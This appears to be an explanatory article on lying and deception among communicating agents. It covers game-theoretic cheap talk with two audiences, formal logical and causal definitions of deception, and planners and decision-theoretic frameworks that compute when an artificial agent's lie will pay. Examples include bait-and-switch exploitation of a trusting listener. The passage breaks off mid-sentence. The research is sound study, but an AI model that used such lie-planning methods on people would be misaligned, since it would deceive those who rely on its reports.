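# Lying and deception among communicating agents when rivals share the channel

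## What counts as a lie when friends and rivals hear the same words?

Game theory, philosophy and computer science all study lying and deception among agents that exchange messages but want different things, so that a speaker may gain by misinforming a listener. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it knows and wants, such as a person, a firm, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Designers of such programs at first set the problem aside. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) quotes a warning that one early language for messages between programs allowed only sincere contributions and so was no use for electronic commerce or negotiation.

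Most theories of lying involve one speaker and one listener, but many real channels include more people. A message on an open radio frequency or across a card table reaches both the speaker's friends and rivals, so the speaker cannot inform one group without informing the other.

### A report over open radio

A scout has found out which of two sites, north or south, holds a supply depot, and this is her private information. She reports over open radio, where a teammate and a rival both hear her. Before the report, each listener thinks the two sites equally likely, and each has time to drive to only one. Reaching the depot is worth 2 to the teammate and 3 to the rival, and both can load up if both arrive. The scout's payoff, a number that measures how well an outcome suits her, is the teammate's gain minus the rival's.

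| Who reaches the depot | Teammate | Rival | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Teammate only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rival only | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game between the scout and the rival alone is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Adding the teammate to the frequency makes it mixed-motive, because the scout's interests partly agree and partly conflict with her audience's. She gives up nothing to send a message, she isn't bound by what she says, and nobody can check it before choosing a site. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk.

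To predict what happens, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone and the beliefs fit the strategies. The message reveals the true state in a separating equilibrium and nothing in a pooling equilibrium. If the scout always told the truth and both listeners believed her, they would both reach the depot and she would get 2 − 3 = −1. She could get 0 by naming the wrong site and sending both astray, so she would switch, and the listeners' trust would no longer fit her behaviour. These stakes therefore rule out a separating equilibrium but allow a pooling one, in which she says the same thing whatever she has seen, the listeners ignore her and guess, and she averages 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the teammate's gain were 4 instead of 2, honesty would be stable, because she would get 1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying when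 the listeners believed her. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons worked out the general conditions for a speaker with two audiences.

### Lies, deception, withholding and ambiguity

Suppose the scout believes the depot is in the north. If she radios "The depot is in the south", she lies, because she is making a statement whose agreed meaning she believes to be false. It is a lie even if nobody believes it, and even if she has misread her map and the depot really is in the south.

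Deception is causing a false belief on purpose and to one's own advantage, and it can be done without lying. "Heavy trucks have been driving to the southern site all morning" can be true and still send the rival south, even though the trucks were carrying gravel. Withholding is saying nothing about something one knows, as when a patrol reports "Patrol complete, returning to base" and leaves out what it found. Ambiguity is a vague statement that avoids a plain falsehood, such as "The depot is at one of the two sites by the river" when both sites lie by the river.

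True words can deceive, and a lie can fail to deceive. If the scout always names the wrong site and the rival has noticed, the rival hears "south" and drives north. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) gives an everyday example in which sellers inflate their claims, buyers discount them, and nobody ends up with a false belief.

### Three formal definitions

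According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition of lying is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one requires the speaker to make a statement they don't believe, intending someone else to believe it. Formal work has had to choose among such conditions, and adding a second listener makes it clear how much depends on the choice. In one case, the scout says "south", the depot is in the north, and both listeners drive south.

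Sakama and colleagues use a logic with three operators. Write C(s, r, σ) for "s communicates σ to r", B(s, σ) for "s believes σ" and I(s, σ) for "s intends that σ". Then s lies to r about σ when three things hold together:

C(s, r, σ) and B(s, not-σ) and I(s, B(r, σ)).

Each formula has one speaker and one hearer, so a broadcast to two hearers must be judged separately for each. The scout wants the rival to believe "south", so she has lied to the rival. She does not want the teammate to believe it, so by the same formula she has not lied to the teammate, who heard the same words. A variant covers cases where the speaker wants the hearer to think that she believes what she says. If the scout knows that the rival has already seen the northern depot, she cannot hope to make the rival believe "south", but she can hope to make the rival think that *she* believes it.

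The same operators also define withholding, in which s believes σ, does not communicate it, and intends that r not believe it, and the half-truth, in which s communicates something true in the expectation that r will infer something false from it. The gravel trucks fit the definition of a half-truth. Sakama and colleagues say deception occurs only when one of these acts brings about the false belief. In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) compared several formal definitions against conditions drawn from philosophy and judged an earlier version of this account of lying the most comprehensive of those reviewed. To apply the account, however, one must already know what the scout intends, and for which listener.

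Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, wanted a definition that would also fit learning programs, whose inner beliefs are a matter of dispute. They therefore read belief and intention off behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting: had the effect already been in place, the agent would have chosen otherwise. A speaker then deceives a listener about a proposition when

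1. the speaker intends to bring about the listener's decision;
2. the listener believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the speaker does not believe it.

When the scout says "south" over the radio, the rival drives south. It would have driven north had it known the facts, so it holds a false belief. Had the rival been heading south anyway, the scout would have told the truth and collected 2. She therefore said "south" to steer the rival, and she has deceived it. Her teammate has also gone to the wrong site. But had he been heading south anyway, she would still have said "south", because the rival would otherwise have made her lose 3. So she has misled her teammate without deceiving him. The definition depends on what the listener does and why the speaker spoke, not on the wording, so the remark about the trucks gets the same two verdicts. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may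 not always reveal beliefs and intentions, and that all-or-nothing belief is a coarse measure.

Sobel works with degrees of belief. In his model the agreed meaning of a message is a set of possible states, and the message is a lie if the true state lies outside the set. No listener appears in that definition at all. "One of the two sites by the river" is true, though not the whole truth. For deception he compares the message sent with the other messages available. Let μ(· | m) be the listener's probabilities after message m. Given the true state θ, message m is deceptive if some other message n leaves θ possible and

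μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a distribution that gives the truth no chance at all. In words, m leaves the listener with the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with pure error. With only two sites this means simply that some other message would have made the truth look more probable.

Suppose the depot is equally likely to be in the north or the south, and both listeners know from experience that the scout always reports a southern depot correctly but reports a northern one as southern half the time. When they hear "south", they give the north a probability of (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3. If they had heard "north", they would have been certain the depot was there. "South" is thus deceptive when the depot is in the north, even though both listeners know the scout's habits and have reasoned correctly. Silence can be deceptive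 in the same way, if an honest report would have brought the listeners nearer the truth. Since the teammate's and the rival's probabilities are equally wrong, the scout has deceived them both. Sobel observes that with more agents an action may deceive only some of them, but on a shared channel that can happen only if the listeners interpret the same words differently.

The definitions differ in how they treat the teammate. For a shared channel, it seems best to use Sobel's definition of a lie, because it depends on the words and the speaker's knowledge, not on what she hoped each listener would think. Deception is better judged separately for each listener and should require purpose, as it does for Ward and colleagues. Without that requirement, every false report that makes the speaker's own teammate fail would count as deceiving the teammate, even if she meant to mislead only the rival and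 accepted her teammate's failure as a consequence.

An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), compares what a listener does with what the listener would have done after observing a fact directly, rather than using beliefs. With two players, a speaker who has an incentive to signal a fact has an incentive to deceive about it exactly when the speaker's policy is not truthful. This equivalence fails with three or more players, because a policy can be untruthful because it would fail to convey the fact under some responses by the other players, yet still convey it under the responses they actually give.

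### Lying in a language that the agents have learned

The scout's English words had meanings before she used her radio, but programs that learn to communicate often start with arbitrary signals that get their meaning only from use. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explains why this makes lies hard to identify. If someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time, a learner cannot tell whether the word means "dog" and the speaker sometimes lies, or whether it means "probably a dog, possibly a tree".

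The essay's main example is a firefly exploring a patch of forest. The patch holds a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predatory firefly of another species with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. Mates flash a signal, and a firefly that sees it concludes that a mate is present. Then a mutant predator begins to flash the same signal. A firefly that sees the predator's flash lowers its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, approaches, and is eaten. This looks like deception by any standard. After the prey species adapts, a firefly that sees a flash assigns probability 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator, which is exactly right. When a predator sends the flash, the firefly now raises its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3.

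Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis, whom the essay quotes, accept the consequence that the predator's flash is sneaky but "not actually misleading or deceptive". The essay takes the opposite view, drawing on Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who propose to fix a signal's meaning by looking only at the branches of the game where speaker and listener share an interest. In those branches the flash means "mate", so the predator's use of it is false. On this view, deception depends on the meaning that signals have between parties with a shared interest.

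A reader's comment under the essay adds a case that weakens the Fallis and Lewis position. A seeker looks for an object that is equally likely to be in any of four directions. Two thirds of witnesses want to help, and the rest want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for the north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which is a step towards the truth. But the probability for the south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker goes south. A test that considers only the probability of the true state therefore misses some clear deceptions. Sobel's test counts this case as deception, because "north" would have served the seeker better. It does not count the adapted fireflies' case, because a predator that stayed dark would have left the prey sure that the patch was empty, so no available signal would have conveyed the truth.

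*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a later post on the same forum, reports Manolo Martínez's more radical view that speaker and listener jointly build a code in which each signal is a codeword, and that it makes little sense to call a single codeword deceptive. One reply to the post argues, and this seems right for populations of any size, that most users of a code use it in a way that rewards listeners who take it at face value, while a few exploit those listeners. As long as listeners can't tell the two groups apart, they must accept being wrong at times, trust everyone less, or put work into filtering.

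The teammate makes such a code possible on the scout's frequency by giving her a reason to keep her signals consistent. If only the rival were listening, her signals could never acquire a meaning, because she would have a reason to break any pattern the rival learned to use. An experimenter who wants to call a learned signal a lie therefore needs a record of the signal's honest use for comparison, for instance from exchanges that only teammates hear.

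### Who hears, and who knows it

A private message reaches only its chosen listener. If the scout tells her teammate "north" and the rival has to guess, the scout averages 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Separate private lines also let her send inconsistent messages, telling each listener something different. Telling the teammate "north" and the rival "south" would earn her 2 if both believed her, but a rival in a zero-sum relation with her has no reason to believe her.

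A public message reaches both teammates and rivals over a shared channel. On that channel, a believed truth yields −1, an uninformative report yields −0.5, and a believed lie yields 0.

A known rival may also overhear a line on which the scout addresses only her teammate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the dictionary definition of lying because under it a speaker can lie to an eavesdropper she isn't addressing. Heidenreich likewise holds that a falsehood told within an eavesdropper's hearing is not in itself a lie. "South" is a lie by the test of agreed meaning, no matter who hears it. The payoffs depend on who knows the rival is listening. If everyone knows, they are the same as on the public channel. If the rival thinks the scout doesn't know, the rival has grounds to take her words as honest talk between teammates, and a false report becomes much more persuasive.

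Finally, the scout may speak in public without knowing which listeners are enemies. If the only listener is a rival with probability q, a believed truth yields an expected 2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q and a believed lie yields 0, so the scout does better by telling the truth only when q is below 0.4. Listeners may also not know whether the speaker is an enemy, as in hidden-role games such as Mafia, where some players secretly work against the group and everyone talks together.

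## How can an agent calculate whether a lie will pay?

A speaker can choose its words the way it chooses any other action, by estimating what will follow from each option and taking the one with the highest expected payoff. It can evaluate a lie in the same way as a true report, a vague one or silence. Predicting the listener's response is the hard part, since the listener may be working out the speaker's motives.

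### What a message is worth

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee (1993), in *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents*, gave this idea a formula. A message m is worth the payoff of the speaker's best action after sending it, minus the payoff of the speaker's best action before:

value of m = U(best action after m) − U(best action before m).

The two payoffs can differ because the speaker expects m to change what the listener does. The formula does not depend on whether m is true. The scout on the open radio expects −0.5 if her listeners have to guess. A lie they believe yields 0, so it is worth 0.5 to her, while a truth they believe yields −1 and is worth −0.5.

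In one of Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's examples, the speaker claims that there is a goal where none exists. This "phantom goal" raises the speaker's expected payoff from 5 to 10 whether or not the listener believes in it, because the listener's best action is the same either way. A made-up game with the same two totals shows how this can happen. Two salvage robots each choose one of two wrecks. Wreck A is worth 10 and wreck B is worth 5 to a robot that goes there alone, but if both robots choose the same wreck, they block each other and get nothing. The speaker's payoff comes first in each cell.

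| Real payoffs | Listener goes to A | Listener goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker goes to A | 0, 0 | 10, 5 |
| Speaker goes to B | 5, 10 | 0, 0 |

Before any message, the listener doesn't know where the speaker will go, so it assumes either wreck is equally likely. Its expected payoff is ½ × 10 = 5 from going to A and 2.5 from going to B, so it heads for A. The speaker foresees this, goes to B and gets 5.

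Now the speaker announces that a second cargo, worth 10, lies beside wreck A and that only the speaker can lift it. There is no such cargo. If there were, the payoffs would be these:

| Payoffs with the phantom cargo | Listener goes to A | Listener goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker goes to A | 10, 0 | 20, 5 |
| Speaker goes to B | 5, 10 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, the speaker would do better at A wherever the listener went. A listener that believes the story therefore expects the speaker to go to A, so it goes to B. The speaker goes to A and collects the real 10, so the lie is worth 10 − 5 = 5.

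A listener that sees through the story knows that the first table still holds, but it can also infer that the speaker told the story to keep it away from A and is now heading there. The listener would then get 0 by going to A and 5 by going to B, so it still goes to B. Further reasoning doesn't change this, because each agent is already making its best choice given where it expects the other to go. The listener would have done better with its receiver switched off, provided the speaker knew this, because the speaker would then not have gone to A.

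The lie also makes the speaker seem unlikely to back down, because a speaker with an extra cargo to collect would have no reason to. A listener who heard only "I am going to A" might go there anyway, hoping the speaker would back down.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also give a variant in which lying gains the speaker nothing. Suppose the listener is a pirate that wants to end up at the same wreck as the speaker, and each wreck is worth 10. The speaker keeps the 10 if the two robots go to different wrecks and loses it to the pirate if they meet. The speaker tells the story of the extra cargo at A. A pirate that believes it goes to A, so the speaker should go to B. A pirate that anticipates this goes to B, so the speaker should go to A, and so on without end. Unless the speaker knows where the pirate will stop reasoning, it has an even chance of being caught and expects 5, the same as if it had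 said nothing.

Talk is also worthless in the Prisoner's Dilemma when both players know the payoffs. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A speaker who defects would get 5 instead of 1 if the listener cooperated, but no promise makes cooperation the listener's best choice, so the speaker's best action yields 1 with or without the message. A lie could still be worth something if it changed what the listener believed about its own payoffs.

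So an agent deciding whether to lie needs to know the listener's payoffs as well as how readily the listener believes what it is told. The salvage robot can gain from a lie that nobody believes, while the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains nothing by lying even to a listener who believes everything.

### Beliefs about the world and about the speaker

The matrices describe a single exchange between agents that know what is at stake. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) extends the calculation to agents that act repeatedly, see only part of the situation and may be unsure what the other agent wants.

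He starts with the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty. The agent cannot directly see the state of the world. At each step it acts, the state may change, and it receives a reward and an imperfect observation. The agent assigns a probability to every possible state, which together make up its belief, and updates this belief by Bayes' theorem after each observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

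An interactive POMDP accounts for other agents by adding a model of them to the state, alongside the physical facts. The model covers what another agent believes, what it wants, what it can do and how well its senses work. That agent may also have beliefs about the first agent's beliefs. To keep this nesting finite, each agent has a level and can model others only at lower levels. A level-2 agent models others as level 1 or 0, a level-1 agent models them as level 0, and a level-0 agent has no model of anyone else.

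*Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions*, a short abstract by Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019), sketched the communicative interactive POMDP, in which agents can also send messages. A message gives probabilities for something the agents can have beliefs about, as in "the chance of rain is 0.6". Silence counts as a message too. The probability in a message doesn't have to match what the speaker believes.

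Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the listener's task with a friend, Joe, who checks the weather in Palo Alto and reports 45 degrees Fahrenheit when the listener expected about 60. How far she should revise her estimate depends on how sure she was of it, whether Joe's app might be set to Chicago, whether he likes to play pranks, and whether he is putting on shorts as he speaks.

The full belief update has a term for each of these considerations. Let i be the agent that is updating and j the other agent. Let s be the physical state, ψ the model that i has of j, and b(s, ψ) the probability that i gave to the pair at the previous step. In the step between, i took action aᵢ and sent message n, while j took action aⱼ and sent message m. Write a for the two actions together, and oᵢ and oⱼ for what the agents observed. The new probability of a state s′ and a model ψ′ is

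b′(s′, ψ′) = α Σ b(s, ψ) Σ Pr(m, aⱼ | ψ) · T(s, a, s′) · Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) · Σ Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) · τ(ψ, aⱼ, m, oⱼ, n, ψ′).

The first sum runs over all earlier states and models, the second over the actions j may have taken, and the third over what j may have observed. The terms are:

- b(s, ψ), the prior: what i already thought about the world and about j.
- Pr(m, aⱼ | ψ), the sincerity term: how likely an agent with the beliefs and wants in ψ would be to send m while doing aⱼ.
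- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the two actions turn state s into s′. Messages do not appear in it, because words do not move anything in the physical world.
- Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ), the probability of i's own observation if the state is now s′.
- Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ), the probability of each observation that j may have made, which measures how well informed j is.
- τ, which equals 1 if j, starting from ψ, would have arrived at ψ′ after acting, sending m, hearing n and observing oⱼ, and equals 0 otherwise.
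- α, a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The message n that i sent enters the formula only through τ. A speaker uses the same formula to predict how its message will change the other agent's beliefs, and so whether that agent will believe a lie.

### The sincerity term

Gmytrasiewicz does not give agents a fixed degree of honesty. He assumes that they are sincere to the extent that it pays, and derives the sincerity term from their expected payoffs. If U(m, a) is what the speaker expects to gain from sending m and doing a, then

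Pr(m, a | ψ) = exp[λU(m, a)] / Σ exp[λU(m′, a′)],

where the sum runs over every pair of message and action open to the speaker. This formula is called a softmax. It makes profitable pairs more likely without ruling out the others. The number λ sets how strictly the speaker maximizes: at λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it settles on the best pair every time.

The scout's payoffs illustrate the formula. Suppose λ is 1, the depot is in the north, and she expects to be believed. If only her teammate is listening, "north" earns her 2 and "south" earns her 0, so the probability that she says "north" is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If only the rival is listening, "north" earns her −3, and the probability falls to about 0.05. Her knowledge and the words available to her are the same in both cases, so the drop comes only from the listener's effect on her payoff.

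With the belief update and the sincerity term in place, an agent can plan. Let V(b) be the value of being in belief b, assuming that the agent chooses well from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning over many steps:

V(b) = max { R(b, n, aᵢ) + γ Σ Pr(m, oᵢ | b, aᵢ) V(b′) }.

The agent takes the maximum over all pairs of a message n and an action aᵢ. R is the immediate reward it expects, minus any penalty for sending the message. The sum runs over the messages and observations that may come back, b′ is the belief that each would produce, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A message with no penalty usually leaves R unchanged. Its value comes through V(b′), because hearing it will change how the other agent acts later.

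The equation also includes the long-term consequences of a lie. If Joe's lie sends his friend out of her hotel in a warm coat on a mild morning, he enjoys the prank now, but she may later retaliate or never believe him again. If Joe plans far enough ahead, he subtracts those consequences from the value of the prank. If she knows that he is aware of them, she has a reason to trust him. If she will never see him again, she lacks that reason and should check the temperature herself.

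Gmytrasiewicz proves that value iteration, the usual solution method, converges for these problems. The method starts from a guess at V, applies the equation to it, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. With rewards of at most 20, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, his bound shows that 79 rounds are enough.

### The listener at the bottom

To apply the sincerity term, the listener has to simulate the speaker, who is simulating the listener one level down. The nesting ends with an agent that has no model of anyone else and so cannot ask why it is being told something. Gmytrasiewicz calls it a literal listener and gives it a simple rule, which is to mix what it believes with what it hears:

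new belief = (1 − β) × old belief + β × message.

If the listener gives the north a probability of 0.5, hears "0.9" and has β = 0.5, it moves to 0.7. With β = 1, it adopts the message. The rule is not Bayesian, and Gmytrasiewicz suggests that β could rise as the listener finds that relying on messages brings rewards. A literal speaker states what it believes with a probability that can rise in the same way, and otherwise says nothing. He notes that literal speakers who say false things would need a richer rule, and cites the drongo, a bird whose false alarm calls scare other animals away from their food.

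The rule chosen for the bottom level affects every level above it. If nobody at the bottom responded to messages, a level-1 speaker would have no reason to send any, and a level-2 listener would have nothing to interpret. If the bottom listener is gullible, a hostile level-1 speaker will plan to lie to it, and a level-2 listener will expect that lie.

*Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) replaces the fixed mixture with a listener that learns from experience. The listener counts how often each message has arrived in each state and estimates the probability of a message as (count + 1) / (total + number of possible messages). It still does not model the speaker's intentions and treats messages as if the environment produced them at some fixed rate.

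In their small worked example, there are two states, and the listener's own sensor is right 85% of the time. The listener thinks it equally likely that the source is always right, right half the time, or always wrong. When its sensor and a message indicate the same state, the listener gives that state a probability of 0.85, the same as it would from the sensor alone, because an unknown source carries no net information. But the probability that the source is always right rises from 1/3 to about 0.57, so later messages will have more influence. In their simulations of a listener that only listened, messages reduced its uncertainty further than observations alone, and after 30 steps its estimates were close to the true message frequencies.

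Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that a more sophisticated speaker could exploit such a listener by bait and switch, but they leave that case for later. Suppose the scout correctly reports a northern depot nine times and a southern one nine times, and the listener learns the truth each time. Under the counting rule, the listener now expects the scout to say "north" with probability 10/11 when the depot is in the north and 1/11 when it is in the south. If the listener has no other evidence, the next report of "north" makes it 91% sure the depot is there, so the scout can save her one lie until it matters most.

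### Two agents and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz demonstrates the belief update with a version of a standard test problem. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a pot of gold behind the other. If both open the gold door, each gets 20. If both open the tiger's door, each loses 50, and if they open different doors, each loses 100. An agent can also wait and listen, for a small penalty. It then hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 60% of the time.

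Each growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An agent that starts at even odds puts the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.6 after one growl from the left, 0.69 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.94 after seven. An agent working alone, with one growl per step from step 2, reaches 0.94 at step 8.

In the version with messages, the agents have the same payoffs and know it, so neither has a reason to deceive the other, and each sincerely reports its current probability. Gmytrasiewicz follows one possible run, in which agent i hears only growls from the left and agent j's reports match i's own.

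| Step | Message received by i | i's probability for the left | i's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | listen |
| 2 | none | 0.6 | listen |
| 3 | "0.6" | 0.77 | listen |
| 4 | "0.77" | 0.88 | listen |
| 5 | "0.88" | 0.94 | open the right door |

Agent i reaches 0.94 at step 5, three steps early, because each of the three messages gave it as much evidence as one extra growl. At step 3, for instance, i has heard two growls itself and can infer from the message "0.6" that j had heard one from the left, for a total of three.

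The update also keeps i from counting the same evidence twice. The "0.77" that i receives at step 4 is based on three growls, but only one is new to i. Another is i's own first growl, which i had reported to j, and i learned of the third from j's earlier message. An agent that treated "0.77" as independent evidence would count those two growls twice, multiplying its odds by 1.5³ instead of 1.5 and reaching 0.94 at step 4.

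Messages also help i predict what j will do, which affects i's payoff. If i is 94% sure that the right door is the safe one, opening it is worth 20 × 0.94 − 50 × 0.06 = 15.8 to i when j is certain to open the same door. It is worth only about 2.4 if j keeps listening, and i loses 100 if j opens the left door.

Gmytrasiewicz works through only this cooperative example, but he describes what would change if i suspected that j had other payoffs. The sincerity term would no longer be zero for a j that had heard a growl from the right and reported 0.6 for the left to lure i to the tiger. Agent i might even expect such a lie, since in its model j takes i for a literal listener. If i thought j equally likely to report its growls faithfully or in reverse, j's first message would carry no information about the tiger. Gmytrasiewicz calls the details beyond the scope of the paper and leaves deception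 and a possible Bayesian lie detector for later work. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz report that their 2021 paper covered both deceptive and cooperative cases, assuming that the bottom listener was gullible.

Support for the framework as a theory of lying therefore comes mostly from its equations, which specify what a speaker must estimate before it lies. The tiger game confirms that the equations handle honest messages sensibly, but it provides no evidence about how often such a planner would lie, or how well its lies would work on a listener that was also planning.

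### Planning a lie with logic

Other researchers' programs plan lies without probabilities or payoffs. In epistemic planning, a program receives a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal about who should believe what, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. The underlying logics treat belief as all or nothing. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, a 2011 paper on the dynamics of lying, defines separate operators for an agent's truthful announcements, lies and bluffs, each made to all the other agents at once.

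In *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements*, Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023) introduce EFP3.0, which they believe is the first planner that can include untruthful announcements in its plans. These can be lies or what they call misleading announcements, in which the speaker does not know whether the statement is true. They motivate the work partly with Zlotkin and Rosenschein's 1991 point about negotiation that an untruthful announcement is sometimes an agent's only way to reach its goal.

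In the main example, agents A, B and C are in a room with a locked box that holds a coin, tails up. Only A has the key. A wants to find out which side is showing and wants B and C to believe the opposite. B and C are looking elsewhere, and only an agent who is looking takes in an announcement. A can succeed in five steps: signal to B to look, signal to C to look, open the box, peek inside, and announce "heads".

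The plan works because of what the planner assumes about listeners. A listener who has no opinion about the coin and cannot infer that the speaker is being untruthful believes the announcement. A listener who already has a firm opinion, even a wrong one, keeps it, as does one who realizes that the statement is false. Listeners in EFP3.0 do not consider what A stands to gain, which the sincerity term is meant to capture. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, a 2021 research proposal, aims for a more flexible planner that would let users define how agents deal with trust, misconceptions and lies.

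Under the same assumptions, an agent can deceive one listener in front of another. If A lets B see the coin before announcing "heads", B keeps its correct belief and only C is deceived. Similarly, if the scout's teammate had already seen the depot, she could broadcast "south" without harming him.

Pham and colleagues also tested the planner on a problem with eavesdroppers. Agents move along a corridor of rooms, and anyone in the speaker's room or a neighbouring room hears the announcement. In the original problem, some agents must learn a fact while others remain ignorant of it. In the new one, some agents must end up believing something false. With nine agents and eleven rooms, EFP3.0 found a ten-step plan in about 903 seconds by trying all shorter plans first. A version of the planner that favours plans that have already met more parts of the goal took 3.5 seconds but needed thirteen steps.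 A speaker in the corridor can choose its audience by changing rooms, but the scout cannot do this on an open frequency.

The search time grows quickly with the length of the plan. For lies about the coin, the exhaustive version took 0.56 seconds for four steps, 4.5 for five and 36 for six. In a problem where three agents share secrets in two rooms, finding a four-step plan with a lie took more than half an hour, and with four agents the planner could not find a three-step plan within an hour. The faster version solved many of these problems in seconds but failed on others that the exhaustive version could solve.

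The logical planner EFP3.0 can determine whether some sequence of actions would leave B and C with a false belief, and it handles any depth of "A believes that B believes". It cannot calculate whether the false belief is worth the effort of creating it, or compare a lie that will probably work with a truth that certainly will. A designer could have a logical planner propose deceptive plans and then use decision theory to estimate their payoffs, but the estimates would still need probabilities for how real listeners respond.

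### Why exact calculation is rarely possible

A communicative interactive POMDP is at least as hard to solve as an ordinary one. Gmytrasiewicz classifies the problem as PSPACE-hard for a fixed number of steps, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. For an unlimited number of steps it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case exactly. Value iteration is guaranteed to converge, so its approximations keep improving, but each round may take far too long.

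Modelling the other agent adds computation. If an agent considers up to M models of the other at each level and reasons l levels deep, it has to solve about Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about 125 for five models and three levels. Messages also make planning harder because each one is a probability, so there are infinitely many to choose from. A planner has to round them to a short list or use approximate methods made for continuous actions.

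Gmytrasiewicz also leaves the language largely unspecified. The agents can exchange probabilities about the present and the future, but they cannot ask questions, give orders or talk about the past. He lists generating insincere messages as an open problem. He argues that the framework extends to many agents, but his equations and the tiger game involve only two.

### Adding a rival to the calculation

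With a teammate and a rival on one channel, the speaker has to predict two responses to a single message. If T is the teammate's action and R is the rival's, the expected payoff of message m is

U(m) = Σ Pr(T, R | m) · u(T, R),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. The scout can work out the two effects separately and add them, because neither listener's gain depends on where the other goes. If the depot held only one truckload, each listener's choice would depend on where it expected the other to go, and she would have to predict the two choices together.

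The rival's presence also changes how the teammate should interpret the scout's report. Suppose λ = 1 and the scout expects her listeners to believe her. If only the teammate is listening, she says "north" about a northern depot with probability 0.88. If the rival is listening too, she gets −1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying, so the probability drops to e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or about 0.27. A teammate who knows this and began with even odds should give the north only a 27% chance when he hears "north", and drive south. He discounts her report because the rival can hear it, even though he and the scout are on the same side. If he didn't know about the rival, he would trust her too much.

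The rival can make the same calculation and will drive south as well. At the next level, a scout who expects both listeners to reverse her words does better to say "north" when the depot is in the north, because both will then go the wrong way. Her listeners should then believe her again. As with the pirate, each level of reasoning reverses the one before. The scout gains from telling the truth only if her two listeners stop at different levels. If the teammate believes "north" and the rival reverses it, she gains 2 by telling the truth and loses 3 by lying.

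Over time, a message also affects the sender's reputation with both listeners. Suppose the scout broadcasts a lie today and both listeners believe it, which is worth 0.5 to her. Tomorrow she will have a private line to her teammate, while the rival will have to guess. She will get 0.5 if her teammate still trusts her and −0.5 if he doesn't and guesses too. His trust is therefore worth 1 tomorrow, or 0.9 today if γ is 0.9. The lie is worthwhile only if the chance of losing his trust is below 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. That chance may be small if he understands that the lie was meant for the rival.

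Computation also grows when each agent has to model two others instead of one. With M candidate models for each and l levels of modelling, the number of problems to solve rises from about Mˡ to about (2M)ˡ, or from 125 to 1,000 with five models and three levels.

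## When will a message heard by both a teammate and a rival be truthful?

A speaker on a shared channel has reason to tell the truth if she gains at least as much from her teammate knowing it as she loses from her rival knowing it. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, formalized this idea as exact conditions. Their model also covers listeners who are friendly on some matters and hostile on others.

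### Two states and two listeners

The world is in one of two states, such as a depot at site 1 or at site 2. The speaker knows which. Two listeners, Q and R, know only the odds. Each chooses action 1 or action 2 and gains by choosing the one that matches the state. Neither listener's gain depends on what the other does. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what she gets from each listener:

| True state | If Q chooses correctly | If R chooses correctly |
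|---|---|---|
| 1 | v₁ | w₁ |
| 2 | v₂ | w₂ |

She gets 0 when a listener chooses wrongly, so each number is her gain or loss when that listener chooses correctly. If w₁ is −5, she loses 5 when R chooses correctly in state 1.

A pooling equilibrium always exists because a speaker everyone ignores has no reason to be informative. A separating equilibrium requires that she would still tell the truth if her listeners believed her.

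In private with Q, the truth earns her v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2, while a lie earns 0 in either state. She is therefore honest with Q if v₁ and v₂ are both at least 0. By the same reasoning, she is honest in private with R if w₁ and w₂ are both at least 0. In public, the truth makes both listeners choose correctly and a lie makes both choose wrongly, so the conditions are

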